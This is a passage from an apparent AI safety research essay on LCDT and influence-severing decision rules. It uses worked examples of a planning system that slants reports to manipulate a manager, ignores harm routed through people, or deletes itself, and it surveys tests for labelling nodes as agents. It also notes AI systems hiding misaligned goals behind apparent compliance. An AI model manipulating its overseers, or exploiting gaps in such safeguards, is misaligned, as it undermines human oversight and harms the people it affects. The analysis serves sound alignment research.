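whenever this is positive and nothing otherwise. A label on a printer that the system has no reason to use is harmless, while a label on its best instrument is expensive. The same three quantities set the threshold for manipulation in the previous section. Persuading a manager and running a test suite look alike in the calculation, and only the label separates them.

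A false label does the most damage at the source of the reward. If Holtman's sensor is wrongly labelled as an agent, every policy scores the same, and the system becomes as unresponsive as it would be if a person gave the reward.

Developers have a fair chance of noticing a false label, because the system neglects an obviously useful tool and earns less than it predicts. Training that rewards performance will also tend to remove an agent label, whether it is false or correct.

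### Harm that passes through a labelled node

Labelling nodes as agents can also make a system more dangerous. An LCDT system ignores every effect of its actions that passes through a node labelled as an agent, including harm that its designers have told it to avoid. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Collman objects that such a system will accept an arbitrarily bad outcome on a path through an agent for a tiny gain on a path without one. He expects it to behave unacceptably with almost any goal, in almost any environment where side effects can hurt people.

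Suppose a system can post a warning that a machine is live. Posting it carries a penalty of 0.1, and an accident carries a penalty of 100. A technician makes a dangerous mistake with probability 0.02 after seeing the warning and 0.10 without it. An ordinary causal planner expects −2.1 if it posts the warning and −10 if it doesn't, so it posts the warning. If the technician is correctly labelled as an agent, an LCDT system with a 50/50 prior expects an accident with probability 0.06 either way. It therefore expects −6.1 if it posts the warning and −6 if it doesn't, so it posts nothing.

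Increasing the penalty for accidents does not change the decision. With a penalty of 1,000, the system compares −60.1 with −60 and still posts nothing. The designers could instead reward posting itself, because the path from the action to that reward does not pass through the technician. But they would have to anticipate each such action, and influence-severing rules were attractive partly because designers did not have to list good and bad behaviour case by case.

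Falsely labelling equipment as an agent makes the system neglect it too. The technician in the example could be replaced by a relief valve that jams less often when the system oils it. If the valve is labelled as an agent, the system stops oiling it for the same reason that it neglects the technician.

Collman's example is a system that deletes itself to free up disk space. The system assumes that its later self will produce the same output whatever it does now, so deletion appears to gain storage and lose nothing. Hubinger replied that this was acceptable, because the system would also delete itself in training, where developers could see the fault and correct it. Collman agreed that LCDT seemed to prevent deception, but he could not see how developers would find a system that consistently did the right thing in training while ignoring its side effects on people.

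Hubinger's reply works well for self-deletion, which is obvious and does little damage in training. It works less well for the technician, because the developers can correct the behaviour only after somebody has the accident or they simulate it. A larger penalty for accidents will not correct it. The reply also depends on the conditions from the previous section, that the overseer is labelled as an agent and that the system cannot recognise training.

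### The dispute over the kite

In the examples so far, the system changes which option a person is likely to choose, but it can also change which options the person has. In Collman's version, the system can either remark on the weather or burn a kite that somebody is flying. The person can steer left, steer right or gesticulate angrily, but can only gesticulate if the kite burns. Suppose the system's prior assigns burning a probability of 0.1. The person then has all three options with probability 0.9 and only gesticulation with probability 0.1. If the person chooses evenly among the available options, the predicted chance of steering is 0.6. Once the kite has burned, the true chance is zero, but the rule keeps the prediction at 0.6.

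Collman argued that almost any action with consequences changes somebody's future options, so an LCDT system must either believe that its actions do nothing or hold contradictory beliefs. Shimi argued that there is no contradiction, because the model the system uses to decide lacks the knowledge that would show the cuts to be unreal. Another commenter doubted that a system able to build causal models would fail to notice the missing links. Hubinger answered that the system should know about the links but would have no reason to abandon LCDT, since it assigns no value to modifying itself.

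Holtman took a middle position because he regards coherence as a matter of degree. He worried, among other things, that the cuts could give the model's mechanisms inputs unlike anything in their training data, and so lead to bad decisions. Collman accepted that the severed models are coherent in their own terms. He had used "incoherent" to mean that they correspond to no distribution over real worlds.

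In practice, the scores can still depend on details of the graph that ought not to matter. Collman points out that a modeller could define the kite as existing if the person is able to fly it, or as existing if the system has not burned it. The two definitions agree in the real world, but after the cut, the kite survives the fire only under the first. Self-deletion has the same ambiguity. Deletion looks useful if an arrow runs straight from it to available memory, but pointless if the arrow passes through the memory that the later self occupies, which the plan holds fixed.

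Collman considered adding a node for the person's future options directly after the system's decision and treating that node as part of an agent. This would make the model consistent, but the system would then predict that its attempt to burn the kite would fail. He worried that it would also expect most of its other actions to achieve almost nothing.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) show how learning makes such impossible worlds more troublesome. In their example, a system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to increase what those players spend on weapons. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with a flashy, expensive mace comes to overrate maces, and also learns something about how to use one. The designers protect the newcomer's ranking of weapons by holding it at its original value in the system's plan, but they don't protect the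 newcomer's knowledge of the game.

To score the manipulative match, the system has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to prefer it. Its data contain no such player, because the match always changes both the player's knowledge and their ranking. The data therefore fit a model in which purchases depend on the ranking as well as one in which they depend on knowledge. The protection works if the system has learned the first model, but if it has learned the second, it promotes the mace exactly as it would have without the protection. More data might include a few such players, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then plan for every player based on the artist's behaviour.

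Holtman, commenting on that post, proposed protecting the player's knowledge too. He acknowledged that protecting one variable after another would gradually weaken the system's ability to increase purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result. LCDT avoids protecting variables one by one by labelling the whole purchase decision as an agent's, but a system rewarded only for purchases then has no reason to prefer one opponent to another.

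### Stability

Influence-severing rules leave side effects in place, so their safety depends on stability, the condition that those side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare something stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Influence-severing rules are best suited to things like this, because they remove skilled manipulation and leave only accidental effects, which such things can usually withstand.

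The technician in the example above is not stable, because neglect alone multiplies the risk of an accident by five. The users in the simulated recommender are not stable either, since their preferences drift even under random recommendations. Holtman gives a starker case in his comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, where every post available to the recommender would change the user's opinions, so those opinions will change whichever post it chooses.

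Side effects can also be systematic. The content that most interests a user today might happen to radicalise them. A recommender that aimed only to match the user's current interests would then radicalise them as reliably as one designed to do so. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they note that a single example can show that something is unstable, while evidence of stability is always empirical and a matter of degree.

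Every agent label therefore relies on the assumption that the labelled thing will be all right if the system stops considering its own effects on that thing. Designers at least have a reason to examine this assumption for people, but when a relief valve is wrongly labelled as an agent, they rely on it without knowing.

### Simulating people instead of influencing them

Shimi and Hubinger respond to many of these drawbacks by proposing to use LCDT for imitation, where the system doesn't need to influence anyone. In their simplest example, a human picks one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the system earns 1 for matching the human's choice. No arrow runs from the system to the human, so LCDT cuts nothing and the system picks the more likely action.

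They want to apply this to HCH, an arrangement of simulated human advisers that Pace credits to Paul Christiano in *Humans Consulting HCH*. An ordinary causal planner meant to imitate HCH could gain by altering its internal model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict. An LCDT system would calculate no benefit from doing so. Hubinger also argues in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that imitation avoids Collman's objection about small gains and large harms. The system can reach only one utility node without going through an agent, and that node measures the difference between the system's next action and HCH's. The system would not delete itself to save disk space, because HCH would not do that.

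The system still has to produce the simulation, and Collman argues that a faithful one must contain parts that need agent labels. If a simulation responds to every input exactly as a person would, any test of agency based on behaviour must classify both the same way. A modeller could avoid the label by representing the simulation as many small parts, none of which is an agent by itself, but the same method would remove the label from real people.

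If the simulated people are labelled as agents, the system cannot judge how to improve the simulation. Suppose an adjustment carries a penalty of 1 and raises the chance of a faithful answer, worth 10, from 0.6 to 0.95. If its effect passes through a simulated person, the system values making the adjustment at 6.75 and leaving the simulation alone at 7.75, as with the test suite, so it leaves the fault in place. The label may correctly describe the simulated person, but it does the same damage as a false one because the influence it blocks here is ordinary debugging.

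Hubinger answered that the problem arises only if the system runs agents internally, which imitating an agent does not strictly require. LCDT would push the system to work out a person's answers by other means. He thought this might well be safer, but conceded that there may be no efficient way to do it. He also noted that any theory based on causal planning has trouble dividing its own decisions into smaller computations. He hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework that he and Shimi were considering as an alternative to causal graphs, would help.

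Collman replied that a system can create agents unintentionally. An adjustment that makes one component of the simulation more useful may also turn it into an agent, and the system would then reason badly about the agent it had made. He suggested a hierarchy in which each LCDT system cuts its links to all agents except LCDT systems at higher levels, so that it could safely create systems of that kind. He doubted this would solve the problem, because a system completely indifferent to its influence on something can hardly be relied on to avoid creating it.

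## Choosing how finely to model people

People have to decide what counts as one node before they can label a causal graph. The budget example represented the manager as a single node, which was easy to label. A more detailed model could split the manager into many interacting parts, and a cruder one could merge the manager with the rest of the building. In either model, an LCDT system may be free to manipulate the manager even though nobody forgot that the manager exists.

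### A person modelled as parts

The first case is Shimi and Hubinger's example of a human modelled as mechanical parts, where LCDT finds no agent and so has no links to cut. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* described two ways a system with such a model might reason. It might conclude that it cannot influence an agent, but that certain inputs to a deterministic biological neural network bring about what it wants. Or it might conclude that it can change a few logic gates in a processor, even though it cannot influence its future self. At a still finer scale, a person is a machine made of proteins, and a model at that scale would represent a manager only as molecules.

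Modellers may have good reasons to go into this much detail. Shimi expected that a competitive LCDT system would need more than a single probability distribution to represent a human, especially if it had to simulate HCH. Collman asked how far the division would have to go. He also suggested that the system might predict a particular person mostly from a general model of humans, to which it adds that person's characteristics. Much of the machinery that predicts the manager would then not be specific to any one person.

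A modeller could divide the manager into four nodes for reading, memory, weighing and signing. Reading leaves a favourable impression with probability 0.4 after a plain report and 0.9 after a slanted one. Memory stores the impression, weighing follows memory, and signing follows weighing. This chain predicts approval exactly as well as the single node did. But if the modeller asks whether each node is an agent, the answer will probably be no for all four. With no node labelled an agent, the plain report is again worth 4 and the slanted one 8, so the system slants its report.

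A model can also leave the manager out. The same commenter imagined a system that reasons from records showing that when similar systems took some action, people responded in the desired way 90% of the time. Shimi answered that LCDT would cut this relationship too, but that works only if the model routes the influence through a node labelled as an agent. A model fitted to past reports and budgets might contain a single arrow from the report to the money, with no node for the manager that could be labelled.

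### Which labels restore the protection

If the modeller labels only signing, LCDT cuts the arrow from weighing to signing, and the values return to 6.5 for the plain report and 5.5 for the slanted one, as when the manager was one labelled node. Labelling reading, memory or weighing instead would work equally well, because all of the influence runs along one chain.

This changes if memory affects the system's utility by a second route. Suppose a manager who remembers a favourable report also praises the project to another department, which is worth 4 to the system. The label on signing doesn't affect this route. Praise adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the value of the plain report and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to that of the slanted one, so the system slants the report again.

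| Labelled parts | Value of plain report | Value of slanted report | System writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 11.6 | Slanted |
| Signing | 8.1 | 9.1 | Slanted |
| Weighing | 8.1 | 9.1 | Slanted |
| Memory | 9.1 | 8.1 | Plain |
| Reading | 9.1 | 8.1 | Plain |
| Signing and praising | 9.1 | 8.1 | Plain |

Every path from the system's decision to its utility that runs through any part of the person must contain at least one labelled node. If so, no path through the person survives the cuts, and the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues rules out an incentive to control any of the person's parts. If even one path has no labelled node, an incentive is possible, and whether it changes the system's choice depends on the numbers. Here the system slants if praise is worth more than 2.

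A modeller can check the condition without knowing any probabilities, by deleting every labelled node from the graph and listing the parts of the person that the system's decision can still reach. If any of those parts still has a path to the utility, the labels are not enough.

Labelling the nodes where influence enters a person, such as reading, requires a complete list of those nodes. Labelling the nodes through which the person affects the utility, such as signing and praising, also requires a complete list. Both lists depend on where we draw the person's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where an observer may count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A manager's notebook could similarly be counted either way. If the manager relies on it in place of memory and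 the system can write in it, the system can influence the weighing node without going through the reading node.

Entrance labels do have the advantage of leaving the rest of the manager intact, so the manager in the plan always acts on what the manager remembers. If only signing has a label, the plan for a slanted report combines a 90% chance of a favourable memory with an independent 65% chance of a signature. Memory and signature then disagree 38% of the time, though in reality they never do. Labelling all four parts raises the figure to 45.5%, because LCDT also cuts the links between them. A learned model has no data on managers whose signatures contradict their memories. Armstrong and Gorman found the same difficulty with players who learn to use a mace without coming to want one.

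### When one node holds too much

Holtman raises the opposite problem in his comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Many graphical models use one node for the state of a large part of the environment, which may include vases, conveyor belts and people. He asks whether such a node represents an agent's decisions.

Neither answer is satisfactory. Suppose one node holds both the manager's decision and the condition of a conveyor belt. The system chooses a report as before, and also decides whether to service the belt. A running belt is worth 5. Servicing costs 1 and raises the chance that the belt runs from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so servicing is worthwhile.

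| Treatment of the node | Report | Belt | System's actual average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | Slanted | Serviced | 11.5 |
| Label on the whole node | Plain | Neglected | 6.5 |
| Split, with a label on the manager only | Plain | Serviced | 7.5 |

The node contains both the manager and the belt, so leaving it unlabelled misses the manager, and labelling it as an agent mislabels the belt. Holtman suggests splitting the node to separate out the humans, which engineers call factoring the state. This gives the best manipulation-free result in the table, but the modeller must first work out which aspects of the state belong to people. That is easy in a hand-drawn model but harder in a learned one, where the node may be a list of thousands of unnamed numbers.

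An algorithm might find some of the divisions. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents one that observes small elements and sorts them, without human labels, into a larger object's interior, its boundary, or its environment. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the interior from everything outside it. It would suit entrance labels, because influence from outside has to cross it. But a conveyor belt has a boundary too, so the algorithm could divide the lump into objects without revealing which one is the manager. Its developers have applied it only to simple systems.

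### Labelling agents at any level of description

One response to the four-part manager is to label as an agent any collection of nodes that forms one at some level of description, rather than judging each node separately. This would protect the four parts because together they make up a manager.

It is hard to decide which descriptions of a system as an agent should count. Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant, since no other behaviour would increase that utility. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a broken thermostat, which an observer could describe as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C. They argue that whether we call a system an agent always depends on earlier choices about its boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and what counts as adapting. They leave open how to make those choices well.

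Finding a description that fits a system proves little if the search is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping makes any neural network an implementation of any algorithm, as long as the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The researchers also tested language models with random, untrained weights on working out who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. The untrained models cannot do this task, yet the researchers found mappings under which swapping internal values changed the output just as the chosen algorithm predicted, 100% of the time. By this standard, somebody could find an agent in almost any sufficiently complicated component, and a system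 that labeled them all as agents could do very little.

Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the empty cases by requiring a non-trivial agent, one whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances when the rules around it change. They prove that the whole is not a non-trivial agent if the mechanism of every part stays fixed whatever happens to the other mechanisms, provided the coarse model is a valid abstraction and keeps the inputs to the whole in full detail. A modeller who knows that a conveyor belt's motor, rollers and switch all follow fixed rules therefore doesn't have to search for an agent among them.

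Unfortunately, the same result can exclude the manager. The four-part model gave reading, memory, weighing and signing fixed rules. A real manager would become more cautious if the company began to dock managers' pay for failed projects, so the rule for weighing would change. A model that leaves this out may predict today's approvals perfectly, but no valid coarse description of it that preserves the inputs will contain a non-trivial agent. The search would then miss the manager in the kind of model it was supposed to handle. Before relying on the search, a modeller has to make sure that the detailed model represents both how a person currently behaves and how their rules adapt.

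It also matters whether a model treats groups as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much to pollute, and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict what happened when citizens' preferences changed. With a voting scheme that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, this model's error was 95% lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change. With median voting it was 89% lower, but when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it was 9% higher than the baseline. Whether a group behaves like an agent can therefore depend on how it reaches decisions.

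A label on a group can protect something that labels on its members do not. Suppose a budget needs approval from a majority of a committee of three labelled managers, and each manager signs independently with a predicted probability of 0.65. The predicted probability of approval is 0.72. If the system can change the procedure so that one signature is enough, that probability rises to 0.96, and the path from the new procedure to the budget does not pass through any manager. A label on the committee's collective decision would intercept that path. If the modeller had put the committee's calendar and printer in the same node as the decision, the label would cover them too.

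### Relying on concepts the model has learned

If a capable world model already contains the concept of an agent, as Shimi and Hubinger hoped, designers could take the labels from it. There is some reason to expect such a concept, because separately trained neural networks often converge on similar internal representations, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observe in *Natural Latents*. They also work out when one model's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

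Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the manager's decision leaves two traces, a signature on a form and an email to the finance office. Either trace alone is enough to determine the decision, which they call redundancy. Once the decision is known, neither trace provides further information about the other, which they call mediation. A hidden variable with both properties is a natural latent. Any other model that makes the same predictions and fully explains the link between the two traces must contain enough information to recover the decision. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

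The guarantee depends on redundancy, so it doesn't hold if the form is the only trace. Even with two traces, it covers information rather than nodes, so the system's model might spread the manager's decision over many internal variables, none of which LCDT could treat as the decision. Somebody would still have to find the decision in the model, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks show that a sufficiently flexible search can seem to find a concept that isn't there. Restricting the search to simple linear mappings avoids this, but it may miss concepts that a network encodes in other ways. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so designers could partially check a result by testing whether the concept of an agent is much easier to locate in the trained model than in an untrained copy.

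Training can also work against the remedy. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* doubted that the rule would hold in very intelligent systems, because the concept of an agent is so natural to learn. Shimi replied that this helps LCDT, which needs the concept to label nodes accurately. But training that rewards performance favours dropping correct labels. If that training shapes the causal model as well as the planner, it will favour models without agent-like concepts for the same reason. Labelling every agent that appears at any level of description doesn't help, because training can favour models in which agents are hard to find at every level.

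Designers could remove this pressure by training the causal model only to predict, then labelling and freezing it before any reward reaches the system. Training only for prediction would not favour leaving the manager out of the model, but it would not guarantee that the manager appears as a single node either, because the single node and the four-part chain predicted approval equally well.

### Representing parts and wholes together

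Keeping both levels in one graph fails if the arrow to the budget still starts from signing. A modeller could draw the four parts, add a summary node called "manager" whose value depends on them, and label the summary as an agent. LCDT would then cut the arrows into the summary node, but no arrows lead out of it, so the reports are still worth 4 and 8.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) explain a more general difficulty in *Factored space models*. Suppose the manager scores a project on several points, averages the scores, and signs with a probability that depends on the average. Someone who knows the average can't predict the signature any better by learning the separate scores, and someone who knows the scores can't predict it any better by learning the average, because they could already calculate it. No causal graph can show both of these facts and also show that the signature depends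 on the scores. This problem arises whenever one variable is an exact function of others, as a whole is of its parts.

Their alternative reworks the finite factored sets that Shimi and Hubinger considered. It starts from a collection of independent factors, like separate coin flips, and every variable is a function of these factors, whether it describes a neuron or a person. A variable's history is, roughly, the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. A modeller could therefore ask whether "the manager approves" depends on the system's choice without first choosing a level of detail.

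That answers only part of the question. In the four-part manager, a designer could cut the dependence at any of four places, and the framework doesn't determine which. It also doesn't identify which of the many functions of the factors are agents. Garrabrant and colleagues only speculate that it may help with understanding agents, and Shimi and Hubinger said they had not explored the idea in detail. Collman thought it promising for problems caused by how someone draws the graph, but not for a system that creates new agents by accident.

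### Extending the whole's protection to its parts

In his reply to the commenter's examples of neural networks and logic gates, Shimi said he wanted the system to know that it has split an agent into parts, and still plan as if it could not influence the agent as a whole. A designer could try to achieve this with a map from parts to people. The map would apply any label on a person to enough of that person's parts to meet the interception condition.

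Causal abstraction offers a way to check such a map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes measures of how far a coarse model is from being a valid abstraction of a detailed one. In its framework, the map assigns each detailed variable to at most one coarse variable. A part that belongs to no person inherits no label and so gets no protection, which means that a map that assigned only weighing and signing to the manager would still allow manipulation through praise. A part that serves several people, like Collman's general model of humans, cannot belong to all of them.

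Passing the label on to every part of a person would avoid gaps but bring back the problem of false labels. The manager's lungs would get the label, for example, so a system that controls the ventilation would plan as if fresh air had no effect on them. Labeling only the points where influences enter the manager's decision would be narrower, provided the map identifies those points.

Theories of how parts combine into an agent could eventually supply the map. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several interacting agents can count as one. The states through which they interact with the outside world become the larger agent's boundary, and the states through which they affect one another become its interior. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask instead when every part benefits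 from joining the whole. They represent each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, which also expresses what the part favours, and combine these distributions by weighted multiplication. Every part can gain when there are three or more outcomes, but when two parts disagree and there are only two outcomes, any weighting that makes one part better off makes the other worse off.

The manager can only approve or refuse. If the manager's caution and ambition favour different choices, a labelling method that required mutual benefit would not recognise them as parts of one agent, even though they belong to one person. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety still lacks a good mathematical account of agents made of agents, one that treats every level as the same kind of thing and can describe real situations. Without one, modellers have to decide for themselves which parts belong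 to which person, and those decisions can be wrong in the same ways as the labels.

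## Testing whether a node is an agent

Once a modeller has chosen the nodes, they must decide whether to label each one an agent. A manager is clearly an agent and a printer clearly isn't, but a graph may also contain harder cases, such as a trained monitor, a program that negotiates prices, or an unnamed variable in a learned model. Researchers have proposed three tests that could settle such cases. The tests produce different errors, and they give conflicting results even for thermostats. None of them measures whether a node can be manipulated, though the labels are meant to guard against manipulation.

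### Changing what a node's actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would choose differently if it learned that its choices had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would be no larger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

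Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are

go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30,

so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If a tester changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap, and the mouse goes left once it has learned of the change. The results also swap if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse lands on its chosen side only a quarter of the time.

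To record such findings, the tester gives every variable in the graph a second node for its mechanism. Here the mechanism nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first, with all the others held fixed, changes the second. The change has to apply in every trial so that the mouse can learn about it. If the tester moves the cheese only once, the mouse can't know and behaves as before.

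An arrow into the mouse's decision rule is not enough to make the mouse an agent. A printer may print more faintly when somebody changes the power supply, but it has no reason for doing so. The full procedure therefore has four steps.

1. Choose a node and another variable that it might care about. Change that variable's mechanism, and give the node a chance to find out.
2. Check whether the node's own rule changes.
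3. Cut the other variable off from everything it affects and repeat the change. If the node still adapts, the variable matters to it for its own sake.
4. Cut the node off from everything it affects and repeat the change. If the node stops adapting, it was adapting for the sake of its effects.

A link that passes all four steps is a terminal link. The node that adapts is labelled an agent, and the variable it adapts to is its utility. In the example, the link from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal, but the link from the ice is not, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

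A node passes the test for agency if it would change its behavior when the consequences of that behavior change. A manager passes if she approves fewer projects after the company starts to dock her pay for failures, and stops reviewing them once her signature becomes a formality. A boiler's relief valve does not pass, because it would keep opening even if an engineer rebuilt the boiler so that opening the valve raised the pressure.

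#### When the procedure is reliable

Kenton and colleagues list four conditions under which the procedure finds every decision, though it may also mislabel some other nodes as decisions. The model must include the agent's utility, or a variable on the path from the decision to the utility. This variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The tester must be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to learn of the change and respond.

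The budget example does not meet these conditions. Its graph contains only the report, the manager's decision and the system's utility, and the manager cares about none of them for their own sake. A tester using this graph could fail to identify the manager as an agent, and would need to add something the manager might care about, such as the project's outcome or the manager's pay.

Ruling out false labels requires stronger assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. Agents must choose optimally after every intervention and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The tester must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. Finally, only decisions may have rules that adapt for the sake of their effects. This last assumption is nearly circular because it excludes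 non-agents that adapt in this way, so a modeller who suspects that one exists can't rely on it to rule out a false label.

#### Agents who work by deterrence

The procedure misses an agent whose utility is not downstream of its decision. Consider a tax inspector who cares only that people file honest returns. An audit happens too late to change the return it examines, but a policy of auditing can make returns more honest because taxpayers adapt to it. However, the procedure holds fixed the rule taxpayers use to decide how to file while it changes other mechanisms, and with that rule fixed, the inspector gains nothing from one auditing policy over another. Kenton and colleagues show that the procedure classifies both an agent in this position and its utility as ordinary chance variables.

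An overseer who spot-checks an AI system's work mainly to deter misbehaviour is in the same position as the inspector. The procedure could therefore fail to label the overseer as an agent, which is the label that matters most for LCDT.

If two agents share a utility, such as a person and a robot that both want what the person wants, the procedure also mistakenly treats all their decisions as one agent's. This error does no harm here because LCDT cuts the links to all of those decisions, whichever agent makes them.

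### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test requires experiments on mechanisms and gives a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead proposes a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how well a variable's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the variable is optimising a given utility function.

To compute the score, a tester chooses a utility function that the node might be pursuing. For every level of expected utility the node could reach, the tester finds the policy that reaches exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of predictions that covers every degree of competence. The tester keeps the policy that best predicts what the node does, and subtracts the accuracy of a uniformly random guess. For a single decision with n options,

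score = max E[log p(choice) − log(1/n)],

where p is the probability that the predicting policy gives to the node's choice, and the maximum runs over the family.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it does so with probability 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to be due to chance.

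The manager scores lower than either mouse. Suppose half the reports are slanted, and the tester hypothesises that the manager wants to approve favourable reports and refuse the rest. The manager approves 90% of the slanted reports and refuses 60% of the plain ones, so the hypothesis is right 75% of the time and the manager scores 0.13. A working relief valve opens whenever the pressure is high and at no other time. On the hypothesis that it wants to keep the boiler safe without wasting steam, the valve scores 0.69. A modeller who labelled nodes as agents in order of their scores, highest first, would label the valve before the manager.

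#### Why a low score proves little

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that a lack of evidence for goals is not evidence that there are none. One reason is that pursuing an easy goal may leave little evidence. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. When the researchers widened the goal from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could now do well. When they let an algorithm search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal explained better than the four-square goal did. By the same reasoning, a person with an easy job may score poorly on the goals in the job description.

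Lack of ability also lowers the score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully. If the 80% mouse can only smell the right direction 80% of the time, it is doing its best, so it counts as fully goal-directed. This correction matters when someone has kept a person badly informed, because that person may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still achieve little.

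An AI system may also hide its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives can look compliant because compliance serves those objectives. This is a less serious problem for labelling, because LCDT depends on whether a node is an agent, not on what the agent wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, if a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese, no way of searching works better than wandering at random, so the mouse's movements can't show whether it wants cheese. Movements also can't easily show whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

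The objection about interaction matters more here, because a graph that needs agent labels always has at least two agents, the system and somebody else. The causal diagrams behind the score describe a single decision-maker, and everything else follows fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's policy, and the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

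Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against more refined methods, because the networks were simple linear ones and the classifiers saw only raw weights, not how the networks responded to inputs.

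### Comparing a goal with a fixed rule

A goal may predict behaviour well when a simple rule would predict it just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore set the two kinds of explanation against each other. The device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The agent explanation is a goal that the system pursues with some rate of mistakes. The tester averages over many possible rules and many possible goals, starts from even odds, and applies Bayes' rule:

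P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)),

where each M is the probability that this kind of explanation gave to the observed behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices based each move on the last move and whatever was in front of them. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative log probability of each path, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

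| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

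The test classified the path with the change of target correctly only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and the device explanation scored better. The test also has no third option, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle on the random path is a device, even though neither explanation fits that path.

Kenton and colleagues object that the test has little evidence to use when a system has only a few possible behaviours. The manager, for example, can only approve or refuse. Suppose the manager approves four of ten plain reports and nine of ten slanted ones. The device explanation is a fixed approval rate for each kind of report, and the only goal on the tester's list is to approve favourable reports and refuse the others. The test then gives a probability of 0.44 that the manager is an agent, close to the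 starting probability of 0.5.

More data makes the result worse. After 200 decisions at the same rates, the odds favour a device by more than 30,000 to 1. This is because the agent explanation assumes a single rate of mistakes, while the manager goes against the supposed goal in 40% of plain reports and 10% of slanted ones. A tester could allow for a different rate in each kind of report, as Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of target, but would first have to suspect that the rates differ.

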